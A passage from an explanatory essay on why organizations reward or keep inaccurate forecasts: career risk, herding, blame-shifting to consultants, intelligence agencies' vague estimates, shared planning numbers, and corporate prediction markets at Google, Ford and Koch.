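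In *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?*, Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011) studied the pay records of a leading Wall Street bank from 1988 to 2005. Their main analysis covers the last 12 of those years, with about 33 analysts a year. For each company an analyst covered, they ranked the analyst's forecast error against the errors of everyone else who covered it, then averaged the ranks into a score from 0 to 100. This score had no detectable relationship with pay. They found the same result with four other measures of accuracy and with the full 18 years of data. The bank's analysts differed in accuracy about as much as analysts in general, so the lack of a relationship was not due to their all being equally accurate.

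Other things did affect pay. Each year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks large investors which analysts have helped them most, and the top-ranked "All-Stars" earned 61% more than comparable colleagues. Analysts also earned about 7% more for every million dollars in share-issue fees that the bank received from the companies they covered. An internal booklet that the bank used to evaluate analysts in 2005 recorded how often they revised their forecasts and how many individual meetings they held with clients (about 140 each on average), but not whether their forecasts were right. The research director said of forecast accuracy, "I have never tracked it", and added that an analyst whom clients listen to and pay for is a good one, whether or not the forecasts are right.

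The bank did track how well the analysts' share recommendations performed, but good performance brought little extra pay unless it was publicly recognized. *The Wall Street Journal* published an annual list of the best stock-pickers. Groysberg and colleagues estimate that an analyst on the list whose recommendations had returned 30% earned about 2% more for the performance itself and 16% more for being on the list. This is what we would expect if the bank valued the appearance of competence. The All-Star title, by contrast, added nothing to pay once the researchers accounted for how many votes an analyst received from investors, so there the bank seems to have paid for satisfied clients rather than for fame.

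Yet the bank did care somewhat about accuracy. Analysts who left for a less prestigious firm, or who disappeared from the database, had made larger errors than others covering the same companies. Groysberg and colleagues call these analysts "fired", although some may have left by choice. They suggest that analysts risk their jobs if they are very inaccurate but gain nothing from being more accurate than usual. A bank that wants to look competent might well treat accuracy this way, since clients are more likely to notice a terrible forecast than one that is slightly better than average.

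Data from a second prestigious bank, covering 1988 to 1993, gave similar results, and research directors at other large banks described similar pay practices. But Groysberg and colleagues warn against applying the findings to less prestigious firms with few star analysts and little share-issue business. They also expect fees from share issues to have mattered less since the 2003 legal settlement, which separated research from investment banking.

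### When the forecast is not the product

Banks may have a better reason for ignoring accuracy, because their clients are paying for something else. A pension fund has its own staff to forecast earnings, so it may want a bank's analyst to explain how an industry works, answer questions quickly and arrange meetings with a company's managers. If so, the analyst's earnings forecast is a by-product, and a bank that based analysts' pay on its accuracy would be rewarding the wrong work.

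The bank's records fit this explanation, since its analysts met clients often and the differences in All-Star status that affected their pay were unrelated to forecast accuracy. But the records don't show which qualities investors were voting for. Groysberg and colleagues leave to future research the question of how much clients' ratings depend on an analyst's industry knowledge, access to company managers and quick answers to questions.

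If clients pay for these things, the lack of a link between accuracy and pay doesn't mean that anyone has made a mistake, and the forecasts may be good enough for the clients' purposes. But this doesn't explain why banks would prefer optimistic forecasts, as some evidence suggests they did.

In 2003 the economists Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik published a study of how analysts' forecasts affected their careers. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than their peers also did better. Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more when analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell, and during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Firms had more to gain from enthusiasm about shares in both situations, so this is the pattern we would expect if the forecasts served to win investors'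 approval.

Some of the optimism may still have been honest. Analysts have some choice about which companies to cover, and they may choose those they think will do well. They will then be disappointed on average, like the government that picks the cheapest-looking bridge. This selection could explain why analysts' forecasts are too high, but it would not by itself explain why the more optimistic of two equally accurate analysts got the better job.

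## Forecasts as protection from blame

The bank in the previous section paid its analysts nothing extra for unusual accuracy, but the very inaccurate ones risked their jobs. People in that position have good reason to ask what will happen to them if a forecast fails. When a famous firm's forecast fails, the manager who relied on it can say that any sensible person would have believed it, but a manager who relied on an unknown forecaster has to explain that choice as well as the failure.

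Suppose a manager can use either a conventional forecast, which is right 60% of the time, or an unconventional one, which is right 75% of the time. If the conventional forecast is wrong, the manager has only a 5% chance of being fired, because most competitors made the same mistake. If the unconventional forecast is wrong, the chance is 30%. The overall risk of being fired is 0.40 × 5% = 2% with the conventional forecast and 0.25 × 30% = 7.5% with the unconventional one. A manager who cares only about keeping the job will therefore choose the less accurate forecast.

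If each failure costs the employer $1 million, this choice raises the expected cost from $250,000 to $400,000. Making the unconventional forecast even more accurate is unlikely to change the manager's mind, since it would have to be right more than 93% of the time to be safer for the manager. A bonus for success might work better. The unconventional forecast makes success 15 percentage points more likely and dismissal 5.5 points more likely, so the manager should choose it if the bonus is worth more than about 37% of what losing the job would cost.

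These figures are invented, but some people in finance describe the same pressure. The investment firm GMO wrote that career risk drives investment behavior in *My Sister's Pension Assets and Agency Problems* (2012). It credited the economist John Maynard Keynes with a rule for professional investors: "never, ever be wrong on your own". GMO competes with the investors it was criticizing, so its account is an illustration rather than evidence.

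### Why it is safer to be wrong together

An employer who punishes lone mistakes more harshly than shared ones may be reasoning correctly. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how such punishment can lead managers to copy each other and ignore their own valuable information.

*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) presents a simple version of their model. Two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment, and the second sees the first's decision before choosing. Each manager is either smart or dumb, but nobody, including the managers, knows which. Each receives a private forecast of whether the investment will succeed, which is informative if the manager is smart and noise if the manager is dumb. Two smart managers always receive the same forecast because they see the same evidence, so they are wrong together when that evidence is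 misleading. Once the result is known, employers revise their opinions of both managers, and the managers care only about those opinions.

Suppose that half of all managers are smart, that smart managers' forecasts are right 80% of the time and dumb managers' 50% of the time, and that the investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. If employers believe that both managers followed their own forecasts, probability theory gives these chances that the second manager is smart:

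| Second manager's decision | Agreed with the first manager | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

A manager who is wrong alone is blamed much more than one who is wrong along with others. Two smart managers never disagree, so if two managers disagree, at least one of them must be dumb, and people mainly suspect the one who was wrong. If both were wrong, they may both be smart but have relied on misleading evidence.

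Now suppose the first manager invests, but the second manager's forecast is unfavorable. The two forecasts cancel out, leaving a 50% chance of success. If the second manager declines to invest, employers will on average see a 33% chance that this manager is smart, halfway between 53% and 13%. If the second manager invests, the average is about 56%, so the second manager copies the first. Employers may realize that second managers always copy, in which case they learn nothing from agreement and their estimate stays at 50%. But copying is still safer as long as employers would assume that a manager who disagreed was honestly following an unfavorable forecast, because they would then lower their estimate to 33%.

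Copying also makes it less useful to average several forecasts. If four forecasters copy the forecast of a fifth, the average of the five contains no more information than that one forecast.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that the result required smart managers to make the same mistakes. With independent mistakes, the second manager in this example can expect a reputation of 45% either way, so has no reason to copy. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this indifference depends on the investment having even odds. If everyone instead initially gives it a 60% chance of success, two conflicting forecasts again cancel out and leave 60%, so the second manager is more likely to look right by investing. If success would earn the employer $1 million and failure would lose it $2 million, the manager would still invest to look right, even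 though the investment loses $200,000 on average.

People may also copy each other because other people's decisions are evidence. A manager who sees ten well-informed competitors avoid a market may reasonably conclude that they have good reason to. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that this kind of copying can produce the same decisions as copying to protect one's reputation. Similar forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the forecasters fear blame.

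Managers have less reason to copy others if they know a lot about their own ability. Those who know they are smart can gain by acting differently, and less able managers may then contradict others just to look smart, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding". *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that a strong reputation also makes copying less likely, partly because it protects managers when things go badly. The original model assumes that managers don't care about profits, so it fits a salaried trustee better than an owner who risks personal savings.

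### Pension funds and their consultants

Pension fund trustees invest other people's money, and many are not investment specialists. They often hire investment consultants to recommend firms and funds to manage the money. Recommending a fund is in effect a forecast that it will do better than similar funds. In 2011, consultants advised on almost $25 trillion worldwide.

Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez (2013), in *Picking winners*, tested these recommendations for actively managed funds of American shares, using surveys from 1999 to 2011 that an average of 29 consultants answered each year. By 2011 these consultants had about 90% of the world consulting market. A fund that gained recommendations from a third of them grew by about 10%, or $0.8 billion, within a year, and a fund that lost as many recommendations shrank by a similar amount.

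Jenkinson and colleagues found no evidence that the funds consultants recommended did better than the others. When they counted every fund equally, the recommended ones returned about 1% less. Size seems to explain that gap, since consultants favored large funds, which did worse. Changes in the recommendations did not predict returns over the next one or two years either. The consultants gave some weight to past returns, but more to other qualities. According to a summary by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, these included a consistent investment philosophy, useful reports and effective presentations.

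The study covered only American shares, where prices quickly reflect good information and skill may be unusually hard to find. It also could not assess individual consultants, because the survey company supplied only totals. *Virtual Reality* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used better data. The British financial regulator had obtained three leading consultants' detailed recommendations from 2006 to 2015, covering several types of investment, and their claims about their own results. The three consultants had about half of the world market.

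On average, the consultants claimed that their recommended funds had beaten market benchmarks by 1.73% a year. Cookson and colleagues found that the funds had earned 0.20% a year less than similar funds. The average institutional fund also beat the market benchmarks before fees, so a consultant who picked funds at random would have appeared skilled. Even the funds that the consultants told clients to leave beat their benchmarks by as much as the recommended ones.

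Some consultants also counted only funds that had stayed on their recommended list for a minimum number of years. A consultant who recommends ten funds and soon drops the four worst can report the results of only the other six. Some included returns from before a fund had joined the database, or left out certain funds for no clear reason. One consultant claimed that 88% of its recommended funds beat their benchmarks over five years, and another claimed 76%. When Cookson and colleagues compared the recommended funds with the typical fund of the same type, only about 52% of them beat it. Clients could not correct for the exaggeration by discounting every claim equally, because ranking the consultants by their claims did not match their ranking by actual results.

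Consultants demand full performance records from fund managers but do not publish their own past recommendations, so clients may simply not know how little the recommendations are worth. Jenkinson and colleagues suggest requiring consultants to publish their past recommendations. Clients should welcome this requirement if ignorance is their only problem.

People may also follow the recommendations to protect themselves. Economists call it an agency problem when someone who makes decisions for others has different interests from theirs. Cookson and colleagues trace one such explanation to a 1992 paper by the economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. In this account, pension officials hire consultants so that they can defend themselves if the chosen fund managers do badly. The advice protects the officials even if it is useless, as long as their superiors respect its source.

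Two findings that Jenkinson and colleagues cite support the idea that institutions use investment consultants as protection from blame. Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal found that the institutions most sensitive to bad headlines were the most likely to use consultants. Howard Jones and Jose Vicente Martinez found that institutions followed consultants' recommendations even when these conflicted with their own expectations of how fund managers would perform. If the institutions had simply believed their consultants, they would presumably have changed their expectations to match.

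Cookson and colleagues also found that the recommended funds strayed slightly less from their benchmarks than other funds, although their returns varied just as much overall. Staying closer to a benchmark makes little difference to pensioners, who lose money when the whole market falls. But it may help a trustee whose board compares each fund with its benchmark, because the fund is less likely to fall noticeably behind.

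Consultants also provide services unrelated to blame. They help trustees set goals, divide money between shares and bonds, and monitor fund managers. According to Cookson and colleagues, their advisory fees for this work average about 0.02% a year on $1 billion, or $200,000. Jenkinson and colleagues cite the same 1992 paper for the idea that clients value "hand-holding" from a trusted adviser who gives them the confidence to choose. Someone who would otherwise leave the money in cash may benefit from that confidence even if the adviser can't pick the best fund.

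British law also requires pension trustees to obtain and consider written advice from someone they reasonably believe to be qualified, so hiring a consultant is weak evidence of their motives. Trustees must consider the adviser's ability and experience, but they don't have to see a scored track record. The rule may therefore encourage them to choose the kind of adviser they would want for protection from blame. None of these studies shows how much of the demand comes from fear of blame, although the finding that clients overrode their own expectations is hard to explain by ignorance alone.

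### Delegation in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can separate fear of punishment from other reasons for delegating a decision. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had Swiss students play a game in groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to the first and second players and 1 each to the other two. The first player could also leave this choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. In some sessions, one of the two disadvantaged players could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from others.

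First players who chose the unfair split themselves received an average penalty of 4.27 points. When they delegated and the second player chose that split, the average penalty was 1.31 points for the first player and 3.96 for the second. 17% of first players delegated when nobody could punish, compared with 56% when punishment was possible. The second player had no special knowledge or skill, so the threat of punishment must explain the increase.

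In a version with ten rounds, the punishers continued to punish mainly the second player, and the share of first players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Even leaving the decision to a computerized die gave first players some protection. They were penalized 2.98 points if the die produced the unfair split, compared with 4.64 points if they chose that split themselves.

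An adviser has less power than Bartling and Fischbacher's second player, since the client still makes the decision. But *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports that first players escaped some punishment even when the person they delegated to could choose only between two unfair outcomes. By contrast, *Shifting blame* (Garofalo and Rott) reports that recipients punished both people more often and more heavily when a spokesperson merely announced the first player's unfair decision. The difference may be that a spokesperson makes no choice to be blamed for. A trustee who picks from a consultant's shortlist is closer to Oexl's case, because the consultant has visibly chosen the options.

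These experimental games show that people can shift blame by involving someone else. They do not measure how much protection a respected forecaster provides, because the players were punishing selfishness, whereas a board that dismisses a manager over a failed forecast is punishing poor judgment.

### Blame for misses and false alarms

The forecast that best protects an intelligence agency from blame may depend on the agency's latest mistake. Critics blamed American agencies for failing to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this pattern "accountability ping-pong". An agency blamed for missing a threat issues warnings on weaker evidence, which leads to more false alarms. When critics blame it for those, it demands stronger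 evidence and becomes more likely to miss the next threat.

Changing the threshold for a warning does not make the agency better at recognizing threats. Suppose it monitors 100 governments, of which 50 will fall. With a low threshold, it warns of 45 of the falls, misses 5, and raises 25 false alarms. With a high threshold, it warns of 25, misses 25, and raises 5 false alarms. Either way, it makes 30 errors. To catch 45 with only 10 false alarms, it would need better evidence or methods. Tetlock and Mellers argue that nobody knows how much improvement is possible, because the agencies have not kept the accuracy scores needed to measure it.

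In *Judging political judgment* (2014), Tetlock and Mellers write that missing a big event is usually worse for a forecaster than predicting one that doesn't happen. The Brier score penalizes equally large errors in either direction by the same amount, so an analyst who wants to avoid blame may report a different probability from one who wants the best score. For example, an analyst who believes an attack has a 10% chance may prefer to say 30%. The warning can still be useful, but readers should know that the number reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse.

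The memory of Iraq seems to have lowered one CIA estimate before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. According to NPR's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the agency's lead analyst was 90% or 95% sure that bin Laden was in the suspected compound. Michael Morell, the deputy director, said 60%, and told President Obama that he was deliberately going somewhat low because he remembered the mistake about Iraq. Morell may have feared blame, but he may also have learned from Iraq that circumstantial evidence can mislead. Bin Laden was there, but a single outcome can't show whether 60% or 95% was the better estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that Obama found the discussion of the differing estimates confusing.

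Analysts who put a number on a forecast risk being blamed even when the number is sound. A perfectly calibrated analyst who makes 50 forecasts at 90% will see about five fail, and a critic can quote any of the five. People also tend to exaggerate how predictable an event was once they know it happened, so the critic may sincerely believe the analyst should have known better. An analyst who writes that a change of policy is "quite possible" can defend the phrase whatever happens. Tetlock and Mellers conclude that agencies judged this way act rationally when they write estimates that nobody can prove wrong.

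Intelligence officials give other reasons for avoiding numbers. The former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack told NPR that a figure such as 67% suggests far more certainty than analysts have. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports that Canadian analysts worried about misleading readers and found probabilities hard to calculate when they knew little about an event. Tetlock and Mellers reply that analysts can express their uncertainty by giving a range, whereas readers may take "quite possible" to mean anything from one in ten to seven in ten. They give more weight to the objection that many political events are unique, but answer that scoring many such forecasts together can still show how accurate the analysts are.

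Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official, called for precise language in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), but his efforts to tie phrases to numbers did not succeed. Many intelligence organizations have since adopted standard terms with numerical ranges, such as 80% to 90% for "highly likely". These ranges make it harder for analysts to reinterpret their words afterwards, though a single number would make it harder still.

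Avoiding a scored record can also leave an agency open to blame. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, point out that critics judge analysts by a few conspicuous failures when there is no such record. When the Arab uprisings of 2011 surprised American agencies, members of Congress treated this as another intelligence failure, and the agencies had no systematic record of successful forecasts to show them. An agency with good analysts could use such a record to defend itself. But it would probably have to keep scores for years before they offered much protection, and in the meantime every failure would be on record with a score.

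Accountability for results can make forecasts more accurate. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who had to answer for their forecasts did better than those who didn't, and accountability for results improved accuracy. However, a tournament scores many forecasts by rules that everyone knows beforehand, while an inquiry after a disaster usually examines a single forecast in hindsight.

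Politicians may have their own reasons to prefer vague estimates. Tetlock and Mellers note that if agencies reported clear probabilities, elected officials would have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. No politician wants to be on record as accepting even a small chance of missing a radiological bomb in an American city. When estimates are vague, politicians can leave that decision to the agency and later blame the agency for either a false alarm or a miss.

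## Forecasts as shared numbers for planning

Planners may also keep a poor forecast because it gives everyone the same number. Suppose a bicycle firm could sell 10,000 bicycles next year. Its frame shop expects to sell 8,000 and makes that many frames, while its purchasing department expects to sell 12,000 and buys wheels for that many. The firm can build only 8,000 bicycles and has 4,000 pairs of wheels left over. If both departments had followed an official forecast of 7,500, the firm would have sold 500 fewer bicycles but had no spare wheels. The official forecast is less accurate than either department's own, yet the firm would probably have done better with it. Arrow's general may have meant something like this when he asked for forecasts that he knew were no good.

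### The weight people give a shared number

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modeled people who want their decisions to match both the facts and other people's decisions. They had central banks and investors in mind, but the mathematics also fits departments that plan for next year's sales. Each department sees the official forecast and has private information, for example from its own customers. The errors in these sources are independent. A source's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a source that is usually close to the truth has high precision.

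Suppose the official forecast typically misses by 1,000 units and each department's private estimate by 500. With errors measured in thousands, the official forecast has precision a = 1/1² = 1, and each private estimate has precision b = 1/0.5² = 4. A department that cared only about predicting sales would weight the two by their precision, giving the official forecast a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

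Now suppose that departments also want their plans to match. Each one plans for (1 − r) times the sales it expects plus r times the average plan it expects from the others, where r measures the strength of the wish to coordinate. Let r be 0.8. A department that thinks the others give the official forecast a weight of 0.2 will expect their plans to lean toward that forecast, so it raises its own weight to 0.33. But the others can reason the same way, so it should go up to 0.41, and then further. The weights settle at

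a / (a + b(1 − r)) = 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56.

The departments now rely mostly on the official forecast, although they trust it no more than before.

This makes errors in the official forecast more harmful. A forecast that is 1,000 units too high raises the average plan by about 560 units instead of 200. The departments' plans typically miss actual sales by about 600 units, compared with 500 if they had no official forecast and each used only its private estimate. Morris and Shin add that people have less reason to pay for private information when they will give it little weight. They also report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were making financial markets too volatile.

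In their model, society gains nothing when people match each other, because one person's gain is another's loss. That may be true of investors guessing what other investors will do, but a firm loses money when its departments' plans don't match. Suppose the firm's cost is 0.2 times the average squared gap between plans and actual sales, plus 0.8 times the average squared gap between each department's plan and the average plan. The cost is 0.25 without an official forecast and 0.11 with one. If the departments ignored their private information and copied the official forecast, the cost would be 0.20, still less than with no official forecast. A firm can have good reason to keep a forecast that is much less accurate than what its departments already know.

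### Disputes about the model

Morris and Shin's result is a weaker warning against publishing better forecasts than some readers thought. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that in their model a more precise public forecast makes decisions less accurate only if a/b is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). This expression is never larger than 1/8, so for this to happen the variance of the public forecast's errors must be more than eight times that of private estimates. He thought this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on analyzing the economy than any private firm. In the departments' case a/b is 0.25 and the limit is 0.12, so a more precise official forecast would make their plans more accurate.

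A public forecast has to be more precise than this to be better than no forecast. Svensson calculated that a must be greater than b(2r − 1), which is 2.4 for the departments, but their official forecast has a precision of only 1. In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted his conclusions but noted that this threshold can be quite high when people care mostly about matching each other. They also doubted that errors are always independent, since official forecasters and everyone else may believe the same flawed conventional wisdom. Even the evidence forecasters use may depend on their own forecasts. A central bank that looks to markets for information about the economy may see only its own influence on them, and a planning office that looks at departments' plans for signs of future sales may see only the influence of its own forecast.

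Later models reached opposite conclusions by changing what the central bank does. James and Lawler (2007) assumed the bank also acts directly on the economy, and found that it should never disclose its information. Gosselin, Lotz and Wyplosz (2006), in *How Much Information Should Interest Rate-Setting Central Banks Reveal?*, assumed the bank's interest rate reveals some of its information anyway, and found that full disclosure is often best.

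People seem to give shared numbers extra weight. In a laboratory test reported in *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2013), participants relied more on public than on private information, especially when their payoffs depended more on matching each other. But they gave public information less weight than the model predicts, apparently because they underestimated how much it revealed about other people's beliefs. Baeriswyl and Cornand found that participants gave too much weight to imprecise public information even as a guide to the facts, so a poor official forecast may do more harm than the wish to coordinate alone would cause.

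### A drug company's monthly meetings

Fildes and Goodwin's *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* describes a company that spent a lot of time agreeing on forecasts and little time checking them. When the study began in 2004, the company, the British subsidiary of an American drug maker, had been using the same forecasting software for seven years to predict sales of about 350 products two months ahead. The researchers interviewed managers, sat in on two forecasting meetings and analyzed more than 3,000 forecasts.

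Each month, logistics managers used the software to produce a baseline forecast for each product. They often changed the result, either by choosing how much sales history to include or by dragging the trend line with a mouse until it "looked right". Staff from logistics, marketing, finance and other departments then held 17 meetings to adjust the forecasts for news about the market. The meetings took about 80 hours of managers' time a month. Senior management required everyone at the meetings to agree on the forecasts and share responsibility for them.

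Much of this work achieved little. The managers' baseline forecasts had a typical error of 14.5%, compared with 14.8% for automatic forecasts, which the researchers simulated with similar software because the managers had kept no record of the originals. The meetings changed 62% of the baseline forecasts and improved only about half of those. Downward adjustments reduced the average error by about 20%, but upward ones increased it by about 11%, probably because the managers were too optimistic about good news. Overall, the meetings improved the forecasts by 5%, but the company could have saved time and made better forecasts by questioning the upward adjustments.

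Fildes and Goodwin say the managers behaved this way partly because they mistakenly believed they could find a cause for nearly every rise or fall in sales. In one meeting, managers discussed why sales had been low in October and high in November. Someone suggested that November was always better, then remembered that it had not been the year before. The process also suited everyone involved. Product managers could show off their knowledge of the market and push forecasts in the directions they preferred. Senior managers got timely forecasts that seemed to come from an advanced system, and the software vendor kept a customer. Nobody measured whether each step improved accuracy, so they had no evidence that the process needed to change.

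The company eventually replaced the software, after its parent company set up a central forecasting team in 2011 and then chose one system for all its regions. The parent mainly wanted the regions to work in the same way, and it didn't compare the accuracy of different forecasting methods first. We would expect this of an organization that cares more about having a common number than an accurate one. But the product managers also gained influence and prestige from the old process, so coordination can't be the whole explanation, and we can't tell from one company how common such behavior is.

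### Forecasts, targets and plans

Agreeing on a number can also commit people to achieving it. In *"Making" Your Numbers* (2018), Mazmanian and Beckman studied the annual budget of a hotel management firm. According to Maryland Smith's *Why the Budgeting Process Matters* (2018), they spent more than six months shadowing employees, attending meetings and interviewing people at work and at home. Each year, middle managers argued over the figures with one another and with top management. Mazmanian and Beckman call this process a ritual because people became emotionally invested as they worked through its stages. By the end, people treated the budget as an undisputed projection of the future. The firm then judged hotels and employees against the budget, and employees worked hard to meet it.

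A number produced in this way is both a prediction of what the hotels will earn and a goal for their staff. Amy Stevens of Rocco Forte Hotels separates the two in Hospitality Net's *Is the Annual Budget Process Still a Necessary Evil for Hotels?* She thinks hotels need an annual budget to measure results against, but calls it "just a snapshot in time" that they wrongly treat as fixed. She thinks they also need forecasts so they can adjust to events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

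A forecast is a statement of what will probably happen, a target is what the organization wants to happen, and a plan is what it intends to do. The right number for each is usually different. Suppose the bicycle firm forecasts sales of 10,000, with a typical error of 1,000. It sets its sales team a target of 11,000, which the team has about a one in six chance of reaching. If each unsold bicycle costs the firm $100 and each missed sale costs it $300, it should plan to build about 10,700 bicycles, which gives it a 300/(300 + 100) = 75% chance of meeting demand.

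If the firm uses 11,000 for everything, finance will budget for revenue that will probably not arrive, and the factory will build 300 bicycles too many. If it uses 10,000 for everything, the factory will run short about half the time, and the sales team will have a target it can often reach without extra effort.

People will also bargain over the forecast once it serves as a target. Fildes and Goodwin cite earlier research in which sales staff benefited from low forecasts because they earned rewards for exceeding them, while operations departments forecast too high to avoid running out of stock. The firm then has no honest estimate of sales on which to base a target or a plan. It can avoid this problem and still coordinate by giving every department the same estimate, target and plan, with each number clearly labeled.

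Labels are particularly important when outsiders use the numbers. Lampland (2010), in *False numbers as formalizing practices*, describes a meeting at an American university where professors kept questioning the number of parking spaces in a long-range plan. An exasperated official finally said, "It's just a false number, o.k.?", and the committee moved on. Lampland argues that planners often need provisional numbers to proceed, and that problems arise when others mistake them for accurate ones.

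### The semiconductor roadmap

The computer chip industry used a shared forecast as a target for more than 20 years, with considerable success. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. The American industry began publishing a detailed roadmap in the early 1990s, and companies from Europe and Asia joined the effort later in the decade. The roadmap gave dates, up to 15 years ahead, by which chip features would shrink to particular sizes, and listed the advances in machines and materials each step would require.

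Chip makers needed common dates because no company could produce a new generation of chips alone. A new machine for printing smaller circuits is little use until other suppliers have developed suitable chemicals and measuring tools. Suppliers have no customers if they finish years too early, and lose customers to rivals if they finish too late. If all the suppliers expect the next generation of chips in 2001 and work toward that date, the chips are much more likely to arrive by then. Because the forecast helps make itself true, its accuracy is hard to score. An AI company's public date for a research goal might have the same effect.

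But the roadmap was only part of the reason for this progress, because chips had been improving at a similar rate for decades before it existed. Companies also tried to beat its dates. The 1994 edition predicted chips with features of 0.18 microns in 2001, but they arrived in 1999, so using the forecast as a target may have made it less accurate. Agreement also could not overcome physical limits. The 2001 edition predicted that processors would run at well over 20 gigahertz by 2016, but overheating kept most of them at around 4.

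### Why coordination does not explain refusing a better forecast

An accurate number coordinates people just as well as an inaccurate one. If the official sales forecast became as precise as the departments' private information, the firm's cost in the earlier calculation would fall from 0.11 to 0.04. The improvement is worth less when matching matters more. With r at 0.99 instead of 0.8, it would reduce the cost by less than 0.01, and the firm might reasonably not bother to improve the forecast. This is a reason to be indifferent to a better forecast, but it doesn't explain why anyone would turn one down at no extra cost.

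A forecast that changes every day is hard to plan around, and a new forecast that only half the departments adopt may be worse than the old one. This could be a reason not to plan directly from an internal prediction market, where the price moves with every trade. But the firm could publish the market's price once a month as its official forecast, and every department could switch on the same day.

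Protzner's *Mind the Gap between Demand and Supply* describes a drinks company that improved its shared forecast. The company first moved responsibility for the forecast from marketing to the supply chain department, which made the forecast more accurate but damaged relations between departments. It then used a fixed formula to combine the departments' separate forecasts into one. This reduced the departments' efforts to skew the forecast and improved the process, while everyone still had a single number to plan with. If a firm rejects even a change like this, a more likely reason is that some of its managers benefit from controlling the old number, as the drug company's product managers did.

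## Accurate forecasts that organizations tried and dropped

Kenneth Arrow's wartime weather group could not forecast better than the historical average. In 2008, he and 21 other economists called prediction markets a "potent research tool" and asked for fewer government restrictions on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026). They cited evidence that market prices could improve on corporate experts' forecasts of printer sales.

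Many large companies and the American and British governments have tried prediction markets or similar platforms, and most later stopped using them. These cases test the explanations better than the story of Arrow's general does, because the organizations had an alternative forecast and sometimes had evidence that it was better.

### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch

The largest study of company markets is by Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, who obtained trading records from Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a producer of fuels, chemicals and building materials. (Koch is anonymous in the published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015).)

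| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Traders | 1,465, from the whole company | 902, from relevant departments | 57, selected by hand |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, such as deadlines and user numbers | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Economic statistics, commodity prices, politics |
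| Reward | Raffle for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter | Lottery for $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
| Market's mean squared error compared with experts' | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

The Ford result is the most impressive, because Ford employs experts to forecast weekly sales and relies on their figures to plan production. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each expert forecast with the market's forecast from just before it was issued. The market's squared error was 26% lower, which means its typical error was about 14% smaller. But they had only 78 comparisons, and if the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would appear about one time in ten.

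Google and Koch had no official forecasts of the same quantities, so the researchers inferred the experts' forecasts from how the questions were set up. For example, Gmail's product manager might divide the possible numbers of new users into five ranges that seemed equally likely, and the researchers would use the midpoint of the middle range as the manager's forecast. These results are statistically much stronger than Ford's, but the experts may have put less effort into choosing the ranges than Ford's experts put into forecasting.

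Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about deadlines. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success and made about 10% of trades. Well-informed colleagues elsewhere in the company bet against them and earned higher returns. Some of the optimism seems to have come from traders' mood, since the prices of good outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher after a 2% rise in Google's shares. The bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the period, as traders gained experience and unsuccessful ones dropped out.

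Ford's markets on new features did worst. They greatly overrated ideas that had only lukewarm support among employees, though the data cover just the first 15 days. Cowgill helped create Google's markets before he became an economist, so he had a stake in the findings, but the study reports these failures in detail.

### How the company markets ended

Google's managers seem to have tolerated unwelcome forecasts. The company's prediction markets covered more than 60% of its quarterly goals, and their prices appeared on the home page of its internal website. At a company-wide meeting, an executive admitted that Google had failed for six quarters to fill a senior post and that employees had bet heavily on failure. The executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", then announced changes to the search, and Google met the goal that quarter.

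Google's first prediction market ended in 2011, according to Dan Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024). *Mantic Monday* says it wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. Schwarz later built a second market, Gleangen, which opened in 2020 and was still Google's internal market in 2026. Gleangen has attracted plenty of forecasts, but turning them into something decision-makers can use has been difficult.

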